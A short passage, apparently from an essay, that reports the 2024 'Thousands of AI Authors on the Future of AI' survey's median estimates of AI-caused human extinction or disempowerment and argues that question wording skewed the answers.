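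The largest survey of AI researchers to ask about these outcomes, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was conducted in late 2023, before the systems in the 2026 incidents existed. It asked each respondent one of several differently worded questions. The median answer was 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10 per cent when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, but a gap of that size suggests that the wording influenced the answers.
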